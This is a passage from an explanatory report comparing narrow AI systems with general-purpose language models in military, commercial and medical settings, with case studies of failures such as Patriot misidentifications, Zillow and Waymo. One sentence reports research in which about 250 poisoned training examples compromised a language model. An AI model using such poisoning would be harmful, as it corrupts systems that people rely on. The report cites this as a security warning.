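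Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes that let Maven reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is civilian, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven still can't correct the official databases. Nobody has published evidence that the changes work, and the Pentagon had not released its investigation by late November.

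Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. KEYT reported that intelligence analysts had not begun a standard review of the Minab strike by early July, although such reviews almost always start immediately after a notable strike.

### Planning

Military planners were among the first to use general-purpose models heavily, because much of their work is reading reports and comparing options. During the Iran campaign, use of language models in Maven peaked at about 20 billion tokens a day, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. That is an average of 250,000 tokens for each of 80,000 users, about what a heavy civilian user who writes code uses in a day. Token counts don't show how useful the work was, because an agent can use millions of tokens on work that nobody reads, and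 the Pentagon declined to give examples of what its staff had produced with the models.

The war also showed that the Pentagon lacked a good way to plan operations around the munitions it would have over the next 90 days. It is now adding data on supplies, readiness and budgets to Maven, which has already replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

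NATO has adopted Maven too, and announced in August 2026 that its version had reached full operational capability. About 550 people used it during exercises at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). NATO's commitment is serious, but exercises can't show how Maven would perform against Russian jamming and deception.

Narrow systems still have a place in war games. In the US research programme Gamebreaker, which began in 2020, researchers used AI systems to look for ways to exploit the rules of games such as *StarCraft II*, hoping to find strategies that commanders would overlook. These systems can play millions of rounds, far more than any staff officer could. But a winning strategy may depend on a flaw in the game that doesn't exist in a real war.

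### Logistics

Logistics has the largest collection of narrow systems. The US Defense Logistics Agency has more than 200 uses for AI and 55 models at various stages of deployment, according to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI). The US Air Force uses a system called PANDA to predict which parts will fail, so that mechanics can replace them beforehand. Airbus has shown that its Auto'Mate system can refuel several uncrewed aircraft in one operation.

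Maintenance suits narrow AI well because aircraft produce huge amounts of sensor data and mechanics eventually find out whether a prediction was right. However, Wood and colleagues point out that if an engine failure destroys an aircraft, its last sensor readings may be lost too. The model is then trained mostly on data from aircraft that came back, with the least data on the worst failures.

War can also change the goal of maintenance. A model trained in peacetime might schedule an overhaul that would keep a vehicle running for ten years when commanders expect to lose it within a month. That schedule would be useless even if the model predicted wear accurately. Someone has to tell the system about the new goal, which is far easier to do in conversation with a general-purpose model than by retraining a narrow one.

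### Office work and cyber defence

Much of a military's work is like that of any large organisation, and general-purpose models have spread fastest in this kind of work. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, which began with Google's Gemini, now also offers tools from OpenAI and Musk's xAI. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, reports that fewer than half of the department's employees use AI, and that it is unclear whether the resulting work is any good. A percentage increase as large as the one claimed is easy to achieve from a low starting point.

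GAMECHANGER, which searches the Pentagon's policies, is a more careful use of a language model. It confines a general type of model to the narrow job of finding relevant documents and pointing out duplicates and conflicts. It mostly leaves the reading to people, which Wood and colleagues approve of because a summary might replace a legal term with an ordinary synonym and so change what the rule requires.

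They are much harsher about chatbots, and argue that everything a language model produces is a fabrication that often happens to be true. That claim is hard to reconcile with the long, computer-checked proofs that language models produced later in 2026. Their warning about security is more convincing. They cite research in which as few as 250 poisoned training examples compromised a model.

Armed forces have disclosed less about cyber defence than about any other function. Wood and colleagues have no category for it, and RUSI describes it mainly as a potential use. The best public results come from companies, where general-purpose models with some extra security training have found the most software flaws. Armies defend much the same software, so they will probably need similar models, but no military has published figures to confirm this.

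### Who controls the model

An army that relies on a general-purpose model usually has to rent it, because very few organisations can train a model like Claude, and their terms may not suit a defence ministry. By contrast, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images for the US military, has produced its own vision models for Maven.

The Pentagon initially accepted terms that restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. When it renegotiated its July 2025 contract with Anthropic, it demanded that the company drop these restrictions and allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "Supply Chain Risk", which obliges military contractors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six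 months. By spring 2026 Anthropic had challenged the label in court with mixed results.

Claude was hard to replace because it had been the only leading model on the classified networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department would never again depend on a single model. On 1 May the department raised the number of approved suppliers for its most secret networks from one to eight.

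Dees (2026), in *A retired general's warning*, argues that no private company should be able to veto a military use of AI, and wants the government to invest in open models that it can inspect and change. He says China and its partners already adapt open models such as DeepSeek for military and intelligence work, although he names no system in service. In at least one documented experiment, described in 2024, researchers with links to the Chinese military built ChatBIT by further training Meta's open Llama model on military dialogues. They reported test results but no use by troops. ChatBIT suggests that China, like the US, sees general-purpose models as a starting point for military systems, but it doesn't show how widely Chinese forces use them.

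### Thirty days to adopt a new model

In January 2026 the Pentagon published an AI strategy that requires it to adopt the leading companies' new models within 30 days of their release. The strategy also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive rules on testing, contracts and hiring unless a law requires them. A presidential memorandum of 5 June repeated the deadline. It also called for reliable and controllable AI, but according to Kane and Chaudhry it neither assigned an office to ensure this nor provided money for it.

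Kane and Chaudhry support removing unnecessary rules, but they object that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to test what it adopts. It could test its older narrow systems once because they stay the same, but general-purpose models change constantly. The department also missed its July deadline for demonstrating its main AI projects.

They support this with a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from April 2025, so under its own rule the Pentagon should have replaced those models several times since. The argument holds without those figures. Confirming a failure rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 test cases. A computer can score them all in an afternoon if the task is to name a vehicle, but if the task is to summarise intelligence reports, someone has to read every summary. At ten minutes each, testing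 one model on that one task takes 500 hours, or a month's work for three people. A 30-day deadline is therefore feasible only if the department hires the testers.

In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the NGA suggests a way to reduce the burden of retesting. General-purpose models may coordinate the work, but it should be carried out by specialised agents or ordinary functions that the military has tested and approved for one purpose. The military would then have to retest only the coordinator when a new general-purpose model arrived.

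This division makes sense for tasks with clear inputs and outputs, such as calculating a missile's range. It works less well for reading and judging reports, which no narrow tool can take over. Approving each part separately would not have saved the school in Minab either, because every component could have passed its own test while relying on the same outdated label. The military would also have to test the whole chain with some wrong database entries planted in it.

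### The verdict for each function

Narrow AI is most often sufficient for work close to the weapon, where the task is clear and there is little time, and least often sufficient in headquarters and offices.

| Function | Systems in use | Is a narrow system enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Final guidance of drones | Narrow | Yes, to reach a target the pilot has marked; not reliably, to find a camouflaged one |
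| Air defence | Narrow | Yes, against obvious missiles and rockets; doubtful aircraft still need human judgement |
| Image recognition | Narrow | Yes, for a first search; people must check the results, especially in bad weather |
| Target recommendation | Narrow in Israel's known systems, mixed in Maven | Only for ranking known options; checking whether a site is still military takes broader knowledge |
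| Planning | Mixed | No, except for parts such as war games and route calculations |
| Logistics | Mostly narrow | Usually, while conditions and goals stay stable |
| Office work | General-purpose, sometimes confined to one task | No, because the requests are too varied |
| Cyber defence | Mostly undisclosed | Probably not, judging by companies' results |

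## What companies use, and for which tasks

Whether narrow AI is enough for most commercial uses depends on what one counts. Narrow systems make far more decisions than general-purpose models. But most of the money that customers knowingly spend on AI goes to general-purpose models, and firms report using them more often than any other kind of AI.

### Counting decisions, money and firms

Nobody counts automated decisions across the whole economy, but advertising gives an idea of the scale. When a web page loads, software offers the empty space to advertisers, whose software decides in a fraction of a second whether to bid. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties estimated in 2022 that exchanges in the US and Europe sent out about 490 billion such offers a day, not counting Facebook and Amazon. ChatGPT's users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, mostly for private purposes. Even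 if that number has grown tenfold since, narrow systems still make most of the decisions. But one chatbot message can replace an hour's work, which is worth far more than the fraction of a cent that placing one advertisement is worth.

Spending gives a different answer. Todd counts $100 billion in combined annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026. In August You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, put it at $105 billion, up from $30 billion at the start of the year, with about $65 billion of it going to Anthropic. (Annualised revenue is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year.)

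Narrow AI has no comparable figure because buyers seldom pay for it separately. A fraud filter comes with a payment service, and advertisers pay Google for clicks, not for the model that ranks the advertisements. Google and Meta earned about $425 billion from advertising in 2024, according to their annual reports, and nearly all of it depended on such ranking. So general-purpose models lead in sales of AI itself, but narrow systems probably lead in sales that depend on AI. Companies working on generative AI, which produces text, images or code, received about half of private AI investment in 2025, or $170.9 billion of $344.7 billion, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

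For the number of firms, the most useful source is *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a survey of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, because it asked about each kind of AI separately:

| Kind of AI | Share of firms that use it |
|---|---|
| Text generation with large language models | 41% |
| Data processing with machine learning | About 30% |
| Creation of images and other visual content | About 30% |
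| Image processing with machine learning | 20% |
| Robotics | 9% |
| Autonomous vehicles | 3% |

Firms could choose several answers, and 69% chose at least one. These figures probably understate the use of narrow systems. Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) points out that specialised software may contain AI without its users knowing. A shop whose card reader sends every payment through a fraud filter would probably say it doesn't use AI.

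The official US figure is much lower. The Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks, and its results, tabulated in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, show that 25.0% of US employers used AI in the period ending 1 November 2026, up from 17.3% a year earlier. Yet 78% of the American firms in *Firm Data on AI* said they used it in November 2025. The executives in that survey chose from a list of technologies, which may have reminded them of ones they would otherwise have forgotten. The Census Bureau asks a single question, and most of the employers its survey represents are very small.

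Its wording has also changed twice. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, explains that the bureau asked about AI used in "producing goods or services" until November 2025 and then about AI in any business function. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share answering yes was about 12% before the change and 30% soon after. Since 19 October 2026, because of a presidential order, the bureau has asked whether firms use "Super Intelligence or SI", and the national figure has barely moved.

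Large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI. In October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine. The pattern is older than ChatGPT. *AI Adoption in America* (2023) examined a 2018 survey of 850,000 firms and found that fewer than 6% used any of five technologies, such as machine vision and voice recognition, although most very large firms used at least one. Because a count of firms gives a corner shop as much weight as a national bank, it has long greatly understated how many customers narrow AI affects.

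### Advertisements, loans, routes and factory parts

The systems that rank advertisements estimate how likely a person is to click on each one. In simplified form:

expected revenue per view = bid per click × predicted chance of a click

If a shoe shop bids $2 and the predicted chance is 1%, showing its advertisement is worth 2 cents. If a bakery bids $0.50 and the chance is 5%, showing its advertisement is worth 2.5 cents, so the bakery gets the space. A general-purpose model could make this estimate too, but even at a tenth of a cent per request, comparing 100 candidates would cost 10 cents for a space worth 2.5 cents.

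Credit scoring is just as repetitive. The FICO score, which most large US lenders use, relies on five kinds of information from a person's credit report, mainly whether they have paid on time and how much they owe. US law requires a lender to give the main reasons for refusing a loan, which is easier when the model has a few fixed inputs. But the lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and a recession can make the old data misleading.

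The delivery company UPS plans its drivers' routes with a system called ORION. A driver with 120 stops could visit them in about 7 × 10¹⁹⁸ different orders, too many for any computer to try. Route planners of this kind look for changes that improve an existing route while keeping to rules such as promised delivery times. UPS researchers reported in 2017 that ORION saved $300 million to $400 million a year. The work is mostly search rather than learning, and a language model would do it less efficiently.

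In factory inspection, a camera photographs each part and a vision model checks the photo for defects. Suppose one part in 1,000 is defective, and the model catches 99% of the defective parts but also flags 1% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 parts it flags about 11, of which only one is defective. An inspector then has to examine 11 parts instead of 1,000. The model is enough for this task because a false alarm only means that the inspector checks a good part.

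These systems are important in the companies that have them, but many companies don't have them. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed a supplement to the Census Bureau's survey and found that firms with AI were least likely to use it in production, distribution and sourcing.

### One card payment from start to finish

A hypothetical payment shows how a fraud filter works. At two in the morning, someone enters a customer's card number on an electronics shop's website and tries to spend $640.

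The bank receives the amount, the time, the shop's identity and the fact that nobody inserted the card into a reader. Its software adds, from the customer's history, that this is the third payment in ten minutes and that it comes from a device the customer has never used before.

The model turns these inputs into a score, here the probability of fraud. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, so the odds of fraud are 1 to 999 before the bank knows anything else. A new device is 20 times as common among fraudulent payments as among honest ones, a third payment in ten minutes is 10 times as common, and an electronics shop 3 times. If these signs are independent:

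odds of fraud = (1/999) × 20 × 10 × 3 ≈ 0.6
probability of fraud = 0.6 / (1 + 0.6) ≈ 37.5%

(The signs are rarely independent in practice, so banks use models that learn how they combine.)

The bank can approve the payment, decline it, or send a code to the customer's phone. Suppose declining an honest payment costs $30 in lost business, sending a code costs $5 because some customers give up, and the code stops 95% of fraud:

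| Action | Expected cost of a $640 payment | Expected cost of a $10 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.375 × 640 = $240 | 0.375 × 10 = $3.75 |
| Send a code | 5 + 0.375 × 0.05 × 640 = $17 | 5 + 0.375 × 0.05 × 10 = $5.19 |
| Decline | 0.625 × 30 = $18.75 | 0.625 × 30 = $18.75 |

The bank approves a $640 payment if its score is below about 0.8%, declines it if the score is above about 40%, and sends a code if the score is in between. This payment's score is in between, so the bank sends a code, but it would approve a $10 payment with the same score.

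Nobody enters the code, so the payment fails. The next day the customer confirms that the payment wasn't theirs, and the bank stores it as an example of fraud. Other examples arrive much later, because customers often have about four months to dispute a payment. If the bank declines a payment outright, it may never learn whether the payment was legitimate. Some banks therefore let through a small random sample of suspicious payments, so that their training data doesn't reflect only the old model's decisions. Developers then retrain the model on recent cases and compare the new version with the old one before replacing it.

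A broader model can help even within payments. In 2025 the payment company Stripe said that a single large model trained on tens of billions of payments had raised its detection rate for one kind of attack on large merchants from 59% to 97%. These are Stripe's own figures, and the model is still narrow because it handles only payments.

### What 1,614 medical devices do

In the US, companies need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell most AI systems that help diagnose or treat patients. The FDA's public list of authorised AI devices had 1,614 entries after its 4 September 2026 update, 76% of them for radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). RT Medical's *FDA reveals the top 10 radiology AI vendors* gives 1,524 entries at the end of March, with the same share for radiology.

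Most of these devices process or analyse medical images. Of the 211 devices the FDA added in July 2025, 58 were software that automatically processes radiological images, the most common type, according to Carey's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*. Such software might outline an organ, measure a tumour or make a blurred scan clearer. Other devices flag a suspected bleed in the brain so that a radiologist reads that scan first. Nearly all leave the diagnosis to a doctor. One exception is LumineticsCore, which decides by itself whether photographs of the retina show diabetic eye disease.

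The number of devices shows what companies may sell, but not how many hospitals use each one or whether patients benefit. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a July 2026 study that found few devices in many specialties that do a lot of clinical work. A family doctor has to work out what the question is, whereas a scan arrives in a standard format and usually with a clear question.

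### Where general-purpose models have taken hold

Companies mostly use general-purpose models for work with words and code. Bonney and colleagues found that among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85% reported using it for writing or editing, 50% for searching for information or technical help, and 47% for analysing documents. About two-thirds of firms used it for no more than three kinds of task. Even these firms might need more than three narrow systems, because "writing or editing" alone includes job advertisements, apologies to customers and safety instructions.

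Studies collected by Stanford HAI report productivity gains of 14% to 15% in customer support and 26% in software development, with smaller gains in work that needs deeper reasoning. In the best-known customer support study, which covered more than 5,000 workers at a software company, beginners gained the most and experienced workers gained very little. The AI suggested replies and the workers decided whether to use them, so the gain came from workers and AI together.

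Software is the clearest success for general-purpose models, because a computer can run and test the code. But faster programming doesn't necessarily produce more finished software. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a study, reported by *Ars Technica* in October, in which human code review became the bottleneck and took up the time that coding agents had saved.

In research, general-purpose models search the literature, write analysis programs and suggest hypotheses. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) think AI already speeds up research and development, and cite OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem and the use of AlphaFold to study proteins. OpenAI used a general-purpose model, while AlphaFold is a specialist one, so a research company may well need both kinds.

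Few companies let these models act alone. Stanford HAI reports that in 2025, 70% of organisations used generative AI somewhere, but in almost every business function fewer than 10% used agents. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 66% of firms with AI used it only to help people with their tasks, and 2% reported that it had reduced employment.

### Two companies that switched

Amazon replaced narrow systems with general-purpose models in its voice assistant, Alexa. The original software sorted each request into one of many "intents", such as setting a timer, and then extracted details such as the number of minutes. Developers had to define every intent and supply example phrases. In February 2025 Amazon announced Alexa+, which interprets requests using large language models, including Amazon's Nova and Anthropic's Claude.

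Amazon moved Alexa's conversations to general-purpose models because people change their minds halfway through a sentence or ask for three things at once, and nobody can define every possible request in advance. A month before Amazon announced Alexa+, Rohit Prasad, who led its AGI team, told the *Financial Times* that the company still had to deal with invented answers, slow responses and unreliability. Alexa+ still uses narrower, ordinary software for simple actions such as turning on a lamp.

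The home security company Vivint partly returned to fixed rules because they were more reliable. It used Agentforce, a Salesforce product built on language models, to support 2.5 million customers, and had instructed it to send a satisfaction survey after every conversation. *The Information* reported in December 2025 that Agentforce sometimes failed to send the survey, for no apparent reason. Vivint and Salesforce then added rules that send it automatically, but Vivint kept the language model for talking to customers. If a model follows an instruction 98% of the time, it misses 20,000 surveys in a million conversations, and a simple rule would miss almost none.

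In 2024 the payment company Klarna, which people often cite as another reversal, said that its OpenAI-based assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later its chief executive told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and the company began hiring people again. It kept the assistant and didn't switch to narrow AI, so the case shows only that the model wasn't enough by itself.

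### Large revenue, small productivity gains

Annualised revenue of $105 billion suggests that companies badly need general-purpose models, but the benefit in economic statistics appears small so far. The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, believes that AI is beginning to raise US productivity, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve also find small effects so far, and think the recent rise in productivity growth is mostly due to causes that predate generative AI.

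The two companies' revenue and the weak statistics can both be right. Furman puts data centre investment at $840 billion a year, or about 2.5% of US GDP, which implies a GDP of roughly $34 trillion. Even if every customer is American, the companies' revenue is only 0.3% of GDP, and some of it comes from private subscribers.

AI also still assists with only a small part of all work. Todd gives a figure of 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. Suppose these tasks take up the same share of working time, and AI makes people 15% to 26% more productive at them, as in the studies of customer support and software:

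time saved at 15% = 0.057 × (1 − 1/1.15) ≈ 0.7%
time saved at 26% = 0.057 × (1 − 1/1.26) ≈ 1.2%

A total gain of about 1%, spread over several years, would be hard to detect. That estimate is also somewhat generous, since people may spend the saved time checking the output. In July Furman told 冯 (*AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, 2026) that AI had perhaps contributed half a percentage point in total since 2019. He thought most firms hadn't really adopted it, some were temporarily less productive while they learned to use it, and perhaps 10% had made significant gains.

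Executives give mixed answers about whether AI has raised productivity. In *Firm Data on AI*, 89% of executives reported no effect over the previous three years, but on average executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that American executives reported gains, but larger ones than their firms' figures showed.

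The small gains show that most firms can still manage without general-purpose models. A firm that doesn't use one yet is unlikely to be far behind its competitors, except perhaps in software and a few similar industries. The gains don't show that narrow systems would have done better, since few of these studies separate narrow AI from general-purpose AI.

### Which commercial uses need generality

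Ranking advertisements, scoring payments and loans, planning routes, inspecting parts and measuring scans don't require general intelligence. Each system repeats one well-defined task, and the company usually finds out later whether the result was right. Narrow systems can still fail at such tasks, as the property company Zillow found when it used software to price houses.

Programming, open-ended customer questions, contracts and much research need a general system, because the next request may be unlike any before it. An organisation that handles only a few kinds of document could still use a narrow system for them, as in the invoice example.

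Many uses need both a narrow system and a general-purpose model, like the port manager's question about the crane. A lender can have a general-purpose model read an applicant's bank statements and fill in a form, which a narrow credit model then scores. In a hospital, a narrow system can measure a tumour and a general-purpose model can draft the report for the radiologist to correct. When a supplier emails that a delivery will be late, a general-purpose model can extract the new date and a route planner can rearrange the lorries.

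## What happens when a narrow system meets an unforeseen situation

A narrow system usually gives an ordinary-looking answer even when a case is far outside the conditions it was designed for. If a vehicle detector can output only "tank", "lorry" or "nothing", it will label a combine harvester as one of those three. The crew sees a normal label and has no particular reason to doubt it.

### Shortcuts

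Neural networks often reach the right answer by the wrong rule. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls a rule a shortcut if it works on data like the training data but fails elsewhere. Networks that recognise cows well can fail when the cow is on a beach, because they have learned to rely on grass in the background. In a small demonstration, a network learned to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars always appeared in two of the corners and moons in the other two. It passed a test on similar pictures, but did no better than guessing when the shapes were moved.

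A more worrying example is a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

An invented example shows how well this can work. Two hospitals each take 1,000 X-rays, and 30% show pneumonia at one and 2% at the other. Researchers often score such models by the AUC, the chance that a random sick patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one, with ties counting as half. A model that knows only the hospital will do quite well, because 94% of the sick patients and 42% of the healthy ones are at the first hospital:

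AUC = 0.94 × 0.58 + ½ × (0.94 × 0.42 + 0.06 × 0.58) ≈ 76%

At any hospital other than the first two, the model's AUC is 50%, the same as guessing. Testing it on more X-rays from those two hospitals would never reveal the problem.

### Models that are equal in testing and differ in use

Suppose a model is trained to find vehicles in thermal video, and every vehicle in the training video has straight edges and a warm engine. A model that relies on edges and a model that relies on heat will get the same test score, but only the first will find a vehicle that has stood in the cold all night. Nothing in the data favours either, so which one the developers get is a matter of chance.

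D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. They trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random numbers it started from. The 50 copies averaged 75.9% on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's standard score was a poor predictor of its score on damaged pictures.

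A medical model that detects diabetic eye disease had the same problem. Ten versions again differed only in their random starting values, but their performance varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test.

A supplier can retrain a vehicle detector on the same data, report the same accuracy, and deliver an update that works worse in snow than the previous version. The buyer therefore has to test every new version in snow.

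### Why confidence scores don't help much

Most classifiers attach a probability to their answer, which they calculate by comparing the scores of the available answers. If a combine harvester gets a score of 5 for "tank" and 1 for "lorry", then:

probability of tank = e⁵ / (e⁵ + e¹) ≈ 98%

High confidence in the label "tank" means only that it fits the input much better than "lorry" does, and both may fit badly. Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that, for a common kind of neural network, confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction as inputs move further from the training data. A rule that refers low-confidence cases for human review, such as Chow's, will therefore miss these inputs.

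### Opponents who look for the gap

In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a test in which US Marines spent six days walking around a detector so that engineers could train it to recognise people. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling, and one dressed up as a fir tree. The detector missed all eight. A human sentry would have noticed them, but the engineers had trained the detector on people who were walking.

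Go shows that a narrow system can fail in an unforeseen situation even when the rules never change. In 2022 researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, which plays far better than any person. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, mainly by encircling a large ring of KataGo's stones, a danger that KataGo failed to recognise. Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur, learned the method and won 14 games out of 15. KataGo's ordinary results against strong players had not revealed this weakness.

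### Hypertelia

El-Mhamdi and colleagues take the term "hypertelia" partly from Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher of technology who used it in 1958 for tools fitted too closely to one setting. One of his examples is an American electric clock that keeps time by counting the cycles of the mains supply, at 60 a second. In France, where the mains supplies 50, the clock loses ten minutes every hour. In *Culture and technics* (1965), Simondon described cultivated plants and racing dogs in similar terms, because both need constant human care.

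The clock is cheap and accurate because the power station does part of its work, so relying on the station is not bad design. Many narrow systems depend on similar outside help that is easy to overlook. Driverless cars, for example, rely on road crews to repaint lane markings. Hypertelia describes this dependence and does not predict failures, but it suggests a useful exercise for buyers, which is to list everything a system's surroundings must supply and ask who would notice if any of it stopped. El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect the risk to grow as automation divides work into finer tasks, because a person or another algorithm has to define each one.

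### Patriot missiles in Iraq

The Patriot air defence system classifies objects on radar by features such as speed and course. It uses rules written by people rather than machine learning, but it failed in much the same way. On 23 March 2003, a US battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members after the software classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile.

The British inquiry found several causes. The classification rules covered missiles from all over the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The battery lacked some of its communications equipment, so the crew, who had about a minute to decide, couldn't see the wider air picture. Their training had concentrated on generic threats, with little about false alarms.

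On 2 April 2003, a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), crews were by then keeping their launchers on standby as a precaution. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not order anyone to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

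A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in the war, while Iraq had fired nine ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged. If the software misclassified only one sortie in 10,000, it would flag about four friendly aircraft over the same period as those nine missiles. The designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, in which automatic fire makes more sense. The task force recommended giving operators more control, with changes to the software, displays and training, and improving aircraft identification.

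A general-purpose model would probably not have saved the Tornado. It could not have checked the track against the day's flight plans without the connection that the battery lacked, and with that connection a simple lookup would have been enough. The faults lay in the rules, the equipment and the training.

### A target recogniser that was confidently wrong

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of experimental software for recognising missiles. The software's training data came from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant. The testers then gave it data from a different sensor that looked almost straight down at several missiles. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the software was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence.

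Simpson blamed the people who supplied the wrong training data. He announced no specific fix but thought the Air Force should keep developing such systems. Missy Cummings, a former navy pilot who studies automation, calls this kind of system brittle and attributes the problem to too many images from one viewpoint. Driverless car developers can film more streets, but Russian missiles are hard to film from every angle, so military researchers increasingly generate artificial images.

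A general-purpose model that had learned from pictures taken at many angles might have done better. But public pictures of these missiles from above are scarce too, so this is only a guess. A much simpler protection was also available. The sensor's angle is easy to measure, and a few lines of ordinary software could have blocked any answer when that angle fell outside the range in the training data.

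### Zillow's houses

Zillow, an American property website, used software to estimate house prices and bought thousands of houses to resell at a profit. It closed this business in November 2021, after writing down the value of its houses by $304 million in one quarter. It expected to lose up to $265 million more in the next quarter and dismissed about a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices had been far less predictable than the company expected.

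Besides forecasting, the company had a problem with which owners accepted its offers. Suppose every house is worth $400,000, and the software's offers are equally likely to be $20,000 too high or too low. Its average error is zero, and it would do well in a test on all houses. But owners who know what their house is worth accept only the high offers, so the company loses $20,000 on every purchase. The test did not represent the houses the company buys, which are only the ones the software overvalues.

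The *Wall Street Journal* reported that managers, who wanted to buy more houses, had made this worse by raising the offers and making it harder for the company's pricing experts to overrule the software.

A general-purpose model could have read each house's description and the news about builder shortages, and it might have produced better estimates. But owners would still have known more about their houses than Zillow did, and accepted the offers that were too high. Zillow needed to bid less, buy fewer houses and limit its losses, none of which requires better AI.

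### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early treatment matters a great deal. Epic, a medical records software company, gave hundreds of American hospitals a model that warns doctors about patients at risk. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays.

| Measure | Result in Michigan |
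|---|---|
| AUC | 63%, compared with Epic's own figures of 76–83% |
| Sepsis cases for which the model raised an alert | 33% |
| Hospital stays with an alert | 18% |
| Alerted stays in which the patient had sepsis | 12% |
| Sepsis cases the model found where doctors had not given antibiotics in time | 7% of all sepsis cases |

One reason for the gap seems to be that the model relied on signs that doctors already suspected an infection, such as orders for antibiotics, which were among its inputs. A later study at the same university (Kamran et al., 2024) found that the model had an AUC of 87% when predictions from the whole hospital stay were counted. The AUC fell to 62% for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

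Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022 that relied less on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. A general-purpose model could plausibly have helped, because it can read nurses' and doctors' notes. But the more basic failure was that hundreds of hospitals used Epic's model before outsiders had published a thorough test of it.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

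On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. The traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the road. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled cars, while The Voice of San Francisco reports almost 1,600 stoppages. These figures are more likely to count stoppages than separate cars, because Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the area and a car can stop several times. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. According to the SFCTA, stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

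Waymo's developers had planned for dark traffic lights. The cars treat these junctions as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote employee that it is safe to go. In a statement quoted by Stanford CIS, Waymo said a spike in these requests had created a backlog.

In a hypothetical example, 50 employees answer requests for help from driverless cars. Each request takes 30 seconds, so together they can answer 100 a minute. On a normal day they get 20 a minute, and nobody waits. If a power cut raises the number to 150, the queue grows by 50 a minute. After half an hour, 1,500 requests are waiting, and the newest will take 15 minutes to reach the front. Meanwhile, the stalled cars block other cars, which may then need help too.

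Referring unusual cases to a person works well if they turn up one at a time, but a power cut produced hundreds at once. Stanford CIS notes that robotaxis were blocking one another, which is hard to fix one car at a time. San Francisco told the state regulator that its emergency dispatchers had also faced long waits when they tried to reach the robotaxi company.

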